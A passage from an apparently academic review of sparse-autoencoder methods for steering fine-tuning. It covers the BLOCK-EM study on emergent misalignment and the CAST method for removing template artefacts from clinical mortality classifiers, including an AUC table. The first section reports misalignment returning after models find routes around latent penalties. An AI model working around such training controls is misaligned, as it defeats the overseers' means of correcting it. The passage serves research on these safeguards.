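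Casademunt and colleagues warn that a model may find ways around the projection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed this with a related method. They selected 20 SAE latents that can both cause and suppress misalignment, and added a penalty whenever fine-tuning pushes one of them past its value in the original model. For latents that increase with misalignment, the objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k - f_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

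averaged over words, with a mirror-image penalty for latents that decrease.

Penalising the 20 latents reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average after one pass over the data, across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. With further training, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also came back when the researchers froze all layers above the penalised one. The 20 latents had evidently covered only part of the concept, because the researchers searched again and found others in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

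A spurious cue might return more slowly than a malicious persona. Once a model has learned to choose pronouns by grammar, it fits the training data and gains little from the stereotype, whereas a malicious persona may keep making insecure code easier to predict. Training CAFT models on the pronoun task for many more passes could test this.

### Ablation and text deletion in clinical notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, apply the idea to a realistic classifier, which predicts from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. The possible spurious cues are templates, separators and standard phrases. Their method, CAST, queries a language model three times about whether each latent is unrelated to mortality and is either a formatting artefact or a trace of the removal of names. It ablates the latents for which all three answers are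 yes and trains the layers above. Like SHIFT, CAST subtracts only each latent's own contribution and keeps the ablation when the classifier is in use.

Mu and Chen also include the kind of baseline that CAFT's cue tasks lack, which deletes the artefacts from the text before fine-tuning. These are the AUC scores for two clinical language models, with the SAE at two different layers:

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK SAE | CAST, Matryoshka SAE |
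|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |

CAST with a TopK SAE beats deletion in every row, though only by 0.003 in the second. It is less consistent against ordinary fine-tuning, and three of the eight CAST scores are lower than the score without repair. Fewer than 4 percent of the notes belong to patients who died, so the test set has few positive cases and some of these differences may be noise.

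In a separate test on ClinicalBERT, ablating artefact latents improved the predictions, while ablating the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse, so the choice of latents matters. But the test notes come from the same hospital as the training notes and presumably contain the same templates. If a template predicts death at that hospital, stopping the classifier from using it could lower the score. Notes from another hospital, or a test set with the correlation reversed, would better show whether the classifier had stopped using the template.
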